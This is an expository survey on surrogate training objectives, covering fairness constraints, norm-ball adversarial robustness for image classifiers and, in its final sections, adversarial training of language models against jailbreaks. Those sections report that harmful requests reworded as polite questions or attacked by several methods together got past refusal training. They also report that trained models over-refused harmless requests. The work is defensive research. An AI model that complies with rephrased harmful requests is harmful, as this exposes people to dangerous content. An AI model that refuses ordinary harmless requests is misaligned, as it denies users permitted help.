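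Zafar and colleagues derived the constraint from an argument about correlation. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) instead derives it from demographic parity, by replacing the 0-or-1 decisions with straight-line bounds. If all scores lie between $-M$ and $M$ and the acceptance rates may differ by $\Delta$, the derivation limits the absolute difference between average scores to $d = M(\Delta - 1)$. This limit is negative for any $\Delta$ below 1, so no absolute difference can satisfy it. The paper lets the user choose $d$ freely, which makes the constraint usable but removes its link to $\Delta$.

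### Zero covariance, unequal acceptance

Suppose four applicants from group A have scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four from group B have scores of −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both groups average zero, so the covariance between group and score is zero and the classifier meets even the strictest covariance limit. Yet it accepts applicants with positive scores, who make up 75% of group A and 25% of group B. The −3 in group A offsets the three scores of 1, much as very safe answers offset unsafe ones under a limit on average harmfulness.

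Adding the same number to every score changes who gets a loan, but Lohaus and colleagues prove that it never affects the covariance constraint. If the lender adds 2, it accepts 75% of group A and all of group B. If it subtracts 2, it accepts nobody from group A and 25% of group B.

The constraint can also reject fair classifiers. *Fairness-aware Classification* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2019) gives two small datasets where a surrogate based on distance from the decision boundary fails. In one, the surrogate is 0 but the acceptance rates differ by 25 percentage points. In the other, the rates are equal but the surrogate is 0.5. These counterexamples prove that the surrogate neither implies demographic parity nor follows from it, so the covariance constraint is a non-nested surrogate. They don't show how often the surrogate fails.

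The covariance limit works especially badly for flexible classifiers. Lohaus and colleagues trained one on 1,000 people from Adult, a dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. When they allowed the model to be complex, tightening the limit had no effect on the difference in acceptance rates. A complex model can meet the limit by changing a few people's scores by a large amount, which barely affects accuracy and leaves most decisions unchanged. Simpler models have less freedom to do this, and tightening the limit did make their acceptance rates more equal.

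### Why bounding the step function is not enough

In risk management and planning, researchers made conservative approximations by replacing a yes-or-no count with a quantity that is never smaller. This method does not carry over directly to demographic parity, because parity limits the difference between two rates. If a lender knows only that each group's acceptance rate is at most 60%, the rates could still be 60% and 0%. Guaranteeing a small difference requires both an upper and a lower bound on each group's rate.

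Zhang and colleagues therefore use two functions. One common pair is

$$\kappa(f) = \max(0,\,1+f), \qquad \delta(f) = \min(1,\,f),$$

where $\kappa$ lies above the step function and $\delta$ lies below it. The average of $\kappa$ over group A minus the average of $\delta$ over group B gives an upper bound on the difference in acceptance rates, and swapping the functions gives a lower bound. Both constraints are convex for a linear classifier. For the eight applicants, the bounds are 2 and −1, while the true difference is 0.5.

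These bounds are uninformative here, since a difference between two rates always lies between −1 and 1. They are informative for some other classifiers. If everyone in group A scores 1 and everyone in group B scores −1, for example, the lower bound is 1, which is the true difference. But the bounds can never be used to show that a difference is small in absolute value, because the functions $\kappa$ and $\delta$ are at least 1 apart at every score, which puts the upper and lower bounds at least 2 apart.

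Zhang and colleagues tighten the bounds using $R$, the largest difference any classifier could produce on the data, but with this pair of functions the tightened bounds are still at least $2R$ apart. Using these bounds to require a difference smaller than $R$ in both directions therefore rules out every classifier, and every classifier already meets a limit of $R$. They calculate that $R$ is 0.967 for Adult. Lohaus and colleagues found the same problem on a small artificial dataset, where no classifier satisfied the constraints for any limit up to 1.13.

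The method still worked for training. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the limits and reached much smaller differences in acceptance rates than two methods by Zafar's group on Adult and a Dutch dataset about occupations. $R$ is also useful by itself. If 51% of men and 48% of women have a high grade average, no admission rule based only on whether applicants have a high average can accept the two groups at rates more than three percentage points apart, so the college needs no fairness constraint.

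### The surrogate-fairness gap

In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) define the surrogate-fairness gap as the true difference in acceptance rates minus the surrogate's estimate of it. People with scores far from zero are the main cause of this gap. The table shows several surrogates applied to the eight applicants, first with their original scores and then with the scores of −3 and 3 changed to −5 and 5. The classifier makes the same decisions in both cases.

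| What is averaged in each group | A minus B, extremes at ±3 | A minus B, extremes at ±5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions (true difference) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Score (covariance) | 0 | −1.00 |
| $\min(0, f)$ | 0 | −0.50 |
| Hinge, $\max(0, 1+f)$ | 0.50 | 0 |
| Sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-f})$ | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Sigmoid of $4f$ | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The function $\min(0,f)$ comes from a second 2017 paper by Zafar's group. Lohaus and colleagues found that it resembles the true criterion more closely than covariance does, though still not very closely. Here it misses the disparity completely. The hinge is exactly right in the first case, but only by coincidence. The two sigmoids always lie between 0 and 1, so no single person can have a large effect on the average. With an unbounded surrogate, one person with an extreme score can, and such scores are common in practice. Under a covariance constraint, people with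 extreme scores made up about 7.6% of Adult and 5.1% of COMPAS, a dataset about whether criminal defendants reoffend, and the classifier accepted nearly all of them.

Yao and colleagues then trained linear classifiers with each surrogate and measured, in percentage points, the true difference in acceptance rates on new data. They compared men and women in Adult, white and African-American defendants in COMPAS, and two age groups in Bank Marketing, where the task is to predict which clients will open a term deposit.

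| Surrogate in training | Adult | Bank Marketing | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 ± 1.8 | 19.2 ± 0.3 | 28.1 ± 3.5 |
| Score (covariance) | 6.0 ± 2.0 | 3.7 ± 4.1 | 3.9 ± 2.2 |
| Hinge | 5.1 ± 2.5 | 3.5 ± 3.7 | 3.3 ± 2.1 |
| Sigmoid | 3.3 ± 1.1 | 2.1 ± 4.4 | 3.4 ± 1.3 |
| Scaled sigmoid | 2.9 ± 1.0 | 1.4 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 1.8 |

Covariance did far better here than the counterexamples might suggest, removing about two thirds of the disparity in Adult and more than 80% in the other two datasets. The scaled sigmoid did even better, but Adult is the only dataset where its advantage over covariance was large compared with the variation between runs. Classifiers trained with the four surrogates had similar accuracy, two to four percentage points below the unconstrained classifier.

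The fair classifiers were about 89% accurate on the Bank Marketing dataset, roughly the same as predicting that no client will open a deposit. That prediction is right for all but the 11% or so of clients who opened one, and it satisfies demographic parity perfectly. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) describes a similar problem with the convex surrogates from Zafar's group, where the optimal solution is close to the trivial classifier that gives everyone a score of zero. A tighter convex approximation in the same paper gave a better balance between fairness and accuracy.

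A smooth surrogate can also track the true quantity well. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) reports an experiment that aimed to limit the error rate of the worst-off group by training on a smooth loss, using data on deposits at a Portuguese bank. The trade-off between that group's error and overall error had a similar shape whether measured by the smooth loss or by actual mistakes.

### Making the surrogate resemble the count

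Yao and colleagues' scaled sigmoid replaces $f$ with $wf$, where a larger $w$ makes the curve steeper and closer to a step. If every person's smoothed decision is within $\gamma$ of the real one, each group's smoothed acceptance rate is within $\gamma$ of its real rate. So if the smoothed rates differ by at most $\epsilon$, the real rates differ by at most $\epsilon + 2\gamma$.

Yao and colleagues state a smaller bound, $\epsilon/2 + \gamma$. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, adapt it to $\epsilon + \gamma$. Neither bound holds in general. If the smoothed decision is 0.9 for everyone in group A and 0.1 for everyone in group B, then $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.8$. The real difference is 1, which equals $\epsilon + 2\gamma$ and exceeds both published bounds. The approach still works with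 the corrected bound, but a user who needs a guarantee has to set a tighter limit.

A steep curve is harder to train with. At a score of 1, the slope of the sigmoid is 0.20 with $w=1$, 0.07 with $w=4$ and about 0.000002 with $w=16$. With $w=16$, someone with that score has almost no influence on the gradient, even though moving them across the threshold would change the acceptance rate. Yao and colleagues tried values of $w$ from 1 to 16 and kept the one that gave the fairest results on a validation set. They also prove that a moderate value is enough if only a few people have scores near zero.

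The other repair, the balanced surrogate, multiplies one group's surrogate by a factor that makes the gap zero on the training data, and recalculates the factor during training. On the Adult dataset, this reduced the disparity under covariance from 6.0 to 5.3 points but raised it under the scaled sigmoid from 2.9 to 3.7. Matching the training count exactly is of limited use because that count only estimates the rates among future applicants.

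Khatti and colleagues build a different smooth step from the approximation

$$\max(t,0) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\left(t+\sqrt{t^2+\mu}\right),$$

where a smaller $\mu$ gives a sharper corner. They impose it as a hard constraint instead of adding a penalty to the loss, and use an optimization method designed for constraints. They found that steeper versions gave better results without making training harder. The resulting problem isn't convex, but neither is ordinary neural network training, so insisting on a convex fairness constraint gains little there. Khatti and colleagues attribute the popularity of penalties partly to widely available software and to the field's focus on gradient-based algorithms.

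### Using the true count during training

The surrogate need not do all the work. Andrew Cotter and colleagues proposed in 2019 to use the surrogate only where training needs a gradient, and the true count everywhere else. Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022), in *FairGBM*, apply this idea to gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees and is common in finance. Each round has two steps:

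1. The algorithm adds a tree that lowers the prediction error plus $\lambda$ times the surrogate's violation, where $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier.
2. It counts the actual decisions and updates the multiplier in the usual way, but with the true violation of the limit instead of the surrogate's.

The second step uses only the count's value, not its gradient. If the surrogate is too lenient, the true violation stays positive and the multiplier keeps rising.

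But the surrogate still determines the direction of each change. In the example with eight applicants, the absolute difference between average scores is already zero, its lowest possible value, so raising the multiplier does nothing more to equalize the decisions, however unequal they are. Cruz and colleagues say that the surrogate's violation should ideally be at least as large as the true one. They use a smooth upper bound on each group's error rate, but these bounds do not give an upper bound on the difference between the rates.

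As with multiplier methods in reinforcement learning, the theoretical guarantee applies to a model chosen at random from all those produced in training. Boosting doesn't need to store these models separately, since each earlier model is just the first part of the final one. Cruz and colleagues note that the final model alone often performs about as well, but it lacks the guarantee. On five public datasets and a bank-account fraud task, they report better predictions than competing methods at the same level of fairness, with training about ten times faster. Users can also set a fixed false-positive rate, which matters when a bank can investigate only a limited number of alerts.

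Lohaus and colleagues avoid the problem with absolute values by keeping the sign of the surrogate. Their method, SearchFair, gives the signed surrogate a weight $\lambda$ and trains a classifier for different values of $\lambda$. The classifier favours group A at one end of the range and group B at the other. Lohaus and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the true difference in acceptance rates changes continuously between the two ends, so it must be zero somewhere. The algorithm only has to find that value of $\lambda$ by checking the true difference.

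In the eight-applicant example, a larger weight would keep lowering group A's scores relative to group B's even after the averages are equal. Each training run is a convex problem with a single solution, and the method needs several runs but searches over only one number. So for simple classifiers, researchers could keep convex training without giving up the true criterion. The linear surrogate can even serve as the steering term, as long as researchers don't use its value to measure fairness.

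### When the limit meets new applicants

A classifier can satisfy the true fairness criterion on its training data and still violate it on the wider population. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (Xue, Sun and Yurochkin, 2023) proves that when a constraint reduces performance, the probability of such a violation approaches one half as the training set grows. The optimizer stops exactly at the limit because going further would reduce accuracy. Random error in the training data then leaves the true value above the limit about as often as below it, though the violations get smaller with more data.

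The fix is to leave a margin, as HC-RLHF does for average harmfulness. For 95% reliability, the margin is about $1.645\,s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the constraint values over $n$ training examples. The constraint with this margin is hard to optimize directly, so Xue and colleagues instead require the original constraint to hold for every reweighting of the data within a small distance of equal weights. The two versions are nearly equivalent, and standard stochastic algorithms can optimize the second.

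The accuracy lost to reach 95% reliability depends mostly on the amount of data. With 1,000 applicants in each group and acceptance rates near 50%, the one-sided margin is about 3.7 percentage points, so a lender that wants a difference of at most 5 points must train for a difference of at most 1.3. With 100,000 applicants in each group, the margin falls to about 0.4 points. In Yao and colleagues' results for the Adult dataset, each point of reduced disparity lowered accuracy by roughly 0.2 points. At that rate, the margin would lower accuracy by less than one point in the smaller sample and by almost nothing in the larger one, although the last few points of disparity may take more accuracy to remove.

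The proof assumes that future applicants resemble past ones and that the constraint is a smooth function of the classifier's parameters. Because of the second assumption, it guarantees the limit only for a smooth surrogate. The count of decisions can still exceed the limit because of the surrogate-fairness gap.

Optimizing the true count directly can also produce classifiers that look fair in training but violate demographic parity on new data. In the experiments in *Fair and Accurate Regression*, exact constraints tended to produce classifiers that gave many people scores very close to zero, so tiny changes in the data flipped many decisions. Surrogates that depend on the distance from zero discourage this clustering. With a correction for the problem, the paper's tighter approximation did better on new data than the older convex surrogates. A good training objective may therefore need to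 account for how far scores are from zero, even though the fairness criterion does not.

### Groups or individuals

Demographic parity allows a lender to accept the best-qualified half of one group and a random half of another. In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a stricter kind of criterion, individual fairness, which Wang, Wang and Liu (2022), in *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints*, summarize as similar treatment of similar individuals. If $p(x)$ is the probability of accepting applicant $x$, and $d(x,y)$ measures how much two applicants differ in relevant ways, the requirement is

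$$|p(x) - p(y)| \le d(x,y) \quad \text{for every pair of applicants.}$$

Neither kind of criterion implies the other. If the groups differ in their qualifications, treating similar people similarly can still produce unequal acceptance rates.

Ease of optimization may be one reason most of the work on fairness constraints described here concerns groups. Comparing two groups takes one constraint, whereas individual fairness constrains every pair of people, and the 48,842 people in Adult form about 1.2 billion pairs. But each pair's constraint is linear in the probabilities, so the problem is convex, and it involves no step function. If the classifier passes a weighted sum of features through a sigmoid, and $d$ is proportional to the ordinary distance between feature vectors, limiting the size of the weights satisfies all the constraints at once. In that case, individual fairness is easier to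 optimize than demographic parity.

Choosing $d$ is the hard part, because people would have to agree, for example, on whether a score of 600 from a poorly funded school is equivalent to 650 from a wealthy one, and that is often what they disagree about. Demographic parity only requires a record of each person's group and the decision. Equal opportunity also requires knowing who was qualified, which in lending means who would have repaid, and a lender never learns this about the applicants it rejected.

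Law also gave researchers a reason to compare groups. Zhang and colleagues cite a 1975 British law on sex discrimination as the source of a 5-percentage-point limit on the difference in acceptance rates. In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80% rule requires a minority group's rate to be at least 80% of the majority's. A classifier that accepts 5% of the majority and 2% of the minority is within the British limit but fails the American rule, because the minority's rate is only 40% of the majority's.

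The British limit is decades older than the covariance constraint, so the convenience of modern training methods cannot have produced it. Existing legal rules and the need for an agreed measure of similarity seem to explain the focus on groups better than ease of optimization does. Ease of optimization more clearly influenced the next step, when researchers who had already chosen demographic parity replaced acceptance rates with average scores.

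## Small-perturbation robustness as a stand-in for security

A fairness researcher who trains a classifier on average scores can still count its actual decisions afterwards. Researchers who want an image classifier to withstand attack have no such check, because an attacker can send any picture, and often only a person looking at it can say what the right answer was.

Security here means correct behaviour on any input that an attacker could realistically supply. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) defines an adversarial example almost as broadly, as an input designed to make a model err. Most research substitutes a narrower requirement, that the classifier give a picture's known label to every picture within a small distance of it.

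### Balls around pictures

A computer can store a greyscale picture as a list of brightness values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). If $\delta$ is the list of changes to those values, a norm $\lVert\delta\rVert$ measures how large the change is overall. Research on attacks mostly uses four measures:

- $L_0$ is the number of pixels that change (strictly speaking, this is not a norm).
- $L_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes.
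- $L_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel.

The ball of radius $\epsilon$ around a picture $x$ contains every picture $x+\delta$ with $\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon$. A common benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an $L_\infty$ radius of 8/255, so each colour value can change by up to about 3% of its range.

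Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write the robust error of a classifier $f$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\ne y\}\right],$$

where $y$ is the label of $x$ and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A picture counts as an error if the classifier gets anything in its ball wrong. The criterion is therefore a worst case within each ball but an average over pictures, so a classifier with 75% robust accuracy still leaves an attacker a quarter of the pictures to exploit.

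The standard way to lower this error is adversarial training, which replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right].$$

For each training picture, the algorithm follows the gradient to find a change that raises the loss, and pulls the change back whenever it leaves the ball. It then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered picture. The ball makes this easy because pixel values are continuous, which gives the search a gradient to follow, and because staying inside an $L_\infty$ ball only requires capping the change to each pixel.

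Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 784 pixels by 0.02 or −0.02 and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.1 in the harmful direction, the score moves by $784 \times 0.02 \times 0.1 \approx 1.57$. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.056.

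Finding the worst change to a neural network's input is NP-hard in general, so both training and testing rely on an approximate search. A search that misses errors makes a classifier look more robust than it is. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers with better searches had shown 18 proposed defences to be weaker than originally claimed. Proofs that a classifier is robust to every change up to a given size avoid this problem.

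### Why researchers chose the ball

Goodfellow, who helped introduce the small-perturbation test, explains that the main difficulty was labeling. Researchers wanted to know how classifiers behave on inputs outside the dataset, but paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. If a change is small enough, the altered image can keep the original's label, and a computer can do the whole evaluation.

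Goodfellow says that researchers would test every possible picture if they could label them, and calls it a common misconception that the ball is meant to capture changes people can't see. On this account, the radius should be as large as possible without changing the class, which also explains the preference for $L_\infty$. The table uses Goodfellow's measurements on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to compare the closest pair of different digits under each measure with random noise that leaves a digit readable.

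| Measure | Closest pair of different digits | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | 63 | 784 |
| $L_1$ | 19.9 | 116 |
| $L_2$ | 2.83 | 4.8 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.76 | 0.3 |

An $L_2$ ball large enough to include the noise would also include changes that turn one digit into another. Only $L_\infty$ measures the noise as a smaller change than the switch to another digit. Goodfellow adds that $L_0$ and $L_1$ can do better in other examples, and that the choice of norm depends on the application.

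Goodfellow calls the norm ball a "toy game". He considers it useful for basic research because it is clear and difficult, but not a model of real attacks. Researchers hoped that a simple idea would solve the toy problem and also work on inputs that are harder to test. Instead, the best results came from training directly on the test criterion, and the resulting defences did not work outside the ball. A classifier trained to resist $L_\infty$ changes could fail even against changes limited by $L_1$. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests classifiers under several norms because a good result under one can hide failures under another.

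### What attackers can do instead

Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes too small to notice, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match wants to get past an automatic copyright check, but viewers will accept a cropped picture or a film of a television screen. A spammer can design an image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. The most popular example in the literature was a stop sign with subtle alterations that make a self-driving car misread it, but Gilmer and colleagues argue that an attacker could much more easily knock the sign over.

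They count well over fifty papers that nevertheless use the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only within a ball around the original. Even under these rules, an attacker could leave the picture alone and hope that the classifier gets it wrong. Many defences increase the error rate on unaltered pictures, which makes this attack more likely to succeed.

Gilmer and colleagues tested how far robustness extends in the best available defence for MNIST, a model that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained with an $L_\infty$ radius of 0.3. When they altered only the background and left the digit readable, the model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the picture also caused errors, after a median of six attempts. A larger radius would not have helped, because the background changes were so large by every norm that any ball containing them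 would also have contained other digits.

### Why neither definition implies the other

Moving a picture sideways by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but it can change many pixel values a great deal. A classifier can therefore be correct throughout the perturbation ball and still fail on a slightly shifted picture, so small-perturbation robustness does not imply security.

A classifier can also meet the target but fail the surrogate, because a ball can contain pictures that people would label differently. To agree with people, the classifier must change its label inside the ball, which is an error under the surrogate. In an ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed the photograph by 19 in $L_2$, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. No single $L_2$ radius can require the classifier to keep its label when the noise is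 added and change it when the pineapple replaces the goldfinch.

The radius of the ball determines how the two definitions are related. For each picture $x$, let $\epsilon^*(x)$ be the smallest change that would make people give it a different label. If the radius is below $\epsilon^*(x)$ for every picture and an attacker can make all the changes in the ball, the surrogate is a relaxation of the target. If the radius is above $\epsilon^*(x)$ for some pictures, the surrogate is non-nested. Because $\epsilon^*(x)$ varies between pictures, a radius below it for every picture may be too small to be of much use for most of them.

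Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding an ideal distance measure is as hard as solving the original classification problem. Such a measure would always put a picture closer to pictures of its own class than to pictures of any other. Anyone who had it could classify perfectly by keeping one labelled example of each class and giving each new picture the label of the closest example.

### Classifiers that ignore changes people notice

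A classifier that gives every picture the same answer is perfectly stable, but it is useless because it can't tell pictures apart. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows that a milder version of this problem affects classifiers that seem to work well. One simple MNIST defence turns every pixel black or white before classifying the picture. This removes most small changes, but it can also make a picture that people read as a 1 identical to one they read as a 4.

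Jacobsen and colleagues therefore tested for the reverse of the usual error. They changed digits until people read them differently, then checked whether classifiers' labels changed too. When only a few pixels were changed, a defence designed for such changes gave the same label as people 38% of the time, compared with 54% for an undefended classifier. But two other robust classifiers did slightly better than the undefended one. When the changes were small but could affect every pixel, the undefended classifier and almost all the robust ones got every changed digit wrong. These first results showed that robust classifiers miss meaningful changes, but they were weak evidence that robust training causes the problem.

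A year later, the same five researchers (Tramèr et al.) made the comparison clearer. Their program altered 100 test digits under each limit to resemble another class, and one of the researchers altered 50 more by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label. With an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of digits and the researcher on 26%. With a limit of 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%.

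The table shows how often classifiers agreed with people's new labels on the program's successful pictures. Binary-ABS and $L_0$ Sparse are two published defences.

| Classifier | Few pixels changed ($L_0$) | $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3 | $L_\infty$ limit of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, $L_\infty$ radius 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, $L_2$ radius 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
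| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| $L_0$ Sparse | 38% | 19% | 27% |

The undefended classifier did best in every column. The samples are small. The middle column has only about 21 pictures, so 33% is about seven. Some of the figures also involve changes the defence was not designed to ignore, such as changes of 0.4 for a classifier trained with a radius of 0.3. But the pattern also appeared when Tramèr and colleagues trained classifiers with different radii. Agreement with people on the altered digits fell as the radius grew, and even classifiers trained with radii below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones.

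One classifier has a mathematical proof of robustness, which guarantees at least 87% accuracy on the test set under any $L_\infty$ change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 pictures at that limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 handmade pictures, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it assumes that a change within the limit never changes a picture's correct label.

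Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem because MNIST digits are centred and tidy. The number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and changes of up to 0.4 don't affect it much. A classifier can score well by relying on such clues, although people don't read digits that way. Also rotating and shifting the training digits improved agreement with people, but classifiers trained for large $L_\infty$ changes still did worse than an undefended one.

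These experiments all used MNIST, because no other image dataset had classifiers with strong robustness to large changes. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same problem on other datasets as robustness improves. They point out that some researchers had already trained CIFAR-10 classifiers for robustness to changes of up to 32/255, while earlier work had found that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people.

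### The ball as a minimum requirement

Robustness to perturbations within a small ball could still be a minimum requirement for security. An attacker who can upload a picture can also upload a slightly altered copy, so a classifier that fails on the copy is not secure, even if easier attacks exist. Jacobsen and colleagues accept this robustness as a useful benchmark task. Goodfellow defends research on small perturbations as basic science that may later help with security.

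This argument works if the ball is small enough to preserve labels and attackers can alter individual pixels. The usual CIFAR-10 radius does not quite meet the first condition. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested people on altered pictures that had fooled their best classifier. From this small study, they estimate that people's accuracy would level off near 90%, because some altered pictures no longer fit their labels. A classifier that always agreed with people would therefore fail the test on about one picture in ten.

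The argument also supports using the perturbation ball as a test more strongly than using it as a training objective. A classifier that fails a minimum requirement is insecure, but training it to pass can damage its other behaviour, as the digit experiments show.

Training classifiers to resist changes within the ball also lowers their accuracy on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking, with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary classifier is correct on 99.5% of unaltered pictures. The most robust one under the usual $L_\infty$ limit is correct on 93.6%, and on 75.28% under attack. On ImageNet, where the radius is half the usual one for CIFAR-10, the ten most robust classifiers average 77.9% on unaltered pictures, compared with 91% for the best ordinary one.

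This gap exists partly because robust classifiers often use weaker network designs. When robust CIFAR-10 classifiers were compared with published ordinary versions of exactly the same design, the average loss was 7.9 percentage points.

Whether this loss is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gets 99.5% of unaltered pictures right and every attacked one wrong. The most robust classifier then makes fewer mistakes overall if more than about 7% of inputs are attacks that stay inside the ball. Goodfellow reports a similar threshold, 7.1%, for an earlier ImageNet defence. If attackers use other methods, the ordinary classifier may be better even when attacks are common.

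Progress on the benchmark has been slow. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was just over 70% when Bartoldson and colleagues wrote in 2024, and the newest CIFAR-10 entries in Bunzel's survey date from that year. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that larger networks and more data will raise robust accuracy only slowly, up to a limit of about 90%.

### From pixels to word embeddings

Attacks on language models led researchers to a similar stand-in, but for a different reason. The goal is that no prompt should make the model produce harmful content. Labels matter less here, because a harmful answer is wrong whichever prompt led to it. But searching for prompts is hard, because text consists of separate tokens and a prompt cannot change by a small amount the way a pixel can. There are also far too many possible prompts to try them all.

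R2D2, an earlier method by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, searched over text during training and used 2,565 forward passes through the model to produce one adversarial example. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) replaced the text search with a search over embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts its tokens. Because embeddings are continuous, the search can follow a gradient and needs only ten forward and ten backward passes. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that the whole training process needs at least 299 times less computation than R2D2.

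Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), places an $L_2$ ball around the embedding of every token in a harmful prompt $x$. Within these balls it looks for the change $\delta$ that makes a given harmful answer $\hat{y}$ most likely. It then trains the model to give a refusal $y$ instead:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\right].$$

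A further term, computed on ordinary conversations, keeps the model from refusing everything.

This surrogate is also non-nested. Most points in the balls correspond to no text, so nobody could type them, although someone with a copy of the model could feed them in directly. But a reworded request usually lies outside the balls because it uses different tokens.

Even so, much of the robustness carried over to text. Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on 40 harmful requests. CAT made all of them more robust on average against several kinds of text attack. Training the same way without the embedding changes gave no improvement, so those changes were responsible. A variant called CAPO stopped every attack they tried on Phi-3-mini. However, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B trained with CAT remained vulnerable to an attack in which another language model repeatedly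 rewrites the request.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In a simplified linear model, training with a larger radius of embedding changes lowers a bound on the error under text attacks. The bound does not guarantee anything about full-sized models.

Xhonneux and colleagues also found a weakness that the embedding balls do not cover. The harmful requests in the training data were mostly commands, and the trained models tended to refuse commands, including harmless ones such as "Tell me a story", but would accept harmful requests rephrased as polite questions. R2D2, which was trained on text, had the same problem. A wider variety of requests might therefore matter more than a different kind of search.

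### Combining text and embeddings

*MIXAT* (2025) introduces a method of the same name that begins with reworded versions of harmful requests. If $R(x)$ is the set of rewordings of a request, the method trains on

$$\{\,x' + \delta : x' \in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon\,\},$$

so there is a ball around every rewording as well as around the original request. The paper also uses a stricter measure of success. A request counts as broken if at least one of several attacks gets a harmful answer. The table gives the share of 40 requests that were broken after different kinds of training.

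| Model | No defence | Embedding changes only (CAT) | Rewordings only | Both (MixAT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 15% |
| Llama3-8B | 90% | 82.5% | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 85% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% |

CAT looked much stronger when researchers reported each attack separately than when they combined the results. On the retrained Llama3-8B, no single attack succeeded on more than 70% of requests, and two succeeded on none, but together they succeeded on 82.5%. An attacker can try them all, so the combined figure is closer to measuring security.

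The combination worked much better than either part alone. It also worked better than alternating between embedding changes and rewordings without putting balls around the rewordings, which left 22.5% of requests broken on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama3. Training Zephyr took four hours on two processors, compared with six hours and 40 minutes for CAT, because the method needed fewer steps. Another language model could produce the rewordings for under a dollar. Adding a small share of examples from a search over text cut the percentage of requests broken on Zephyr to 7.5%, but training then took almost eight times as long on the same hardware. So researchers could have used a broader surrogate from the start with little extra time or money, though not one that relied heavily on text search.

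Some of the robustness comes from refusing too much. On XSTest's 250 harmless requests, undefended models complied almost every time. After MixAT training, compliance was 74% for Zephyr but 40% to 47% for the other three models, and CAT had similar problems. This resembles the mistakes on altered digits. The models have learned to give the same answer to everything near a harmful request, including requests that someone has changed into harmless ones.

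CAT also gives every training prompt equal weight, which lets easy prompts dominate the average. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, give more weight to prompts on which the model does badly. Apart from a term that does not depend on the losses, their objective is

$$\tau \log \mathbb{E}\left[\exp(\mathcal{L}/\tau)\right],$$

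where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on a prompt. A large $\tau$ gives the ordinary average, and a small one approaches the worst case. If nine prompts have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5, the average is 1.4, and the objective with $\tau = 1$ is 2.85.

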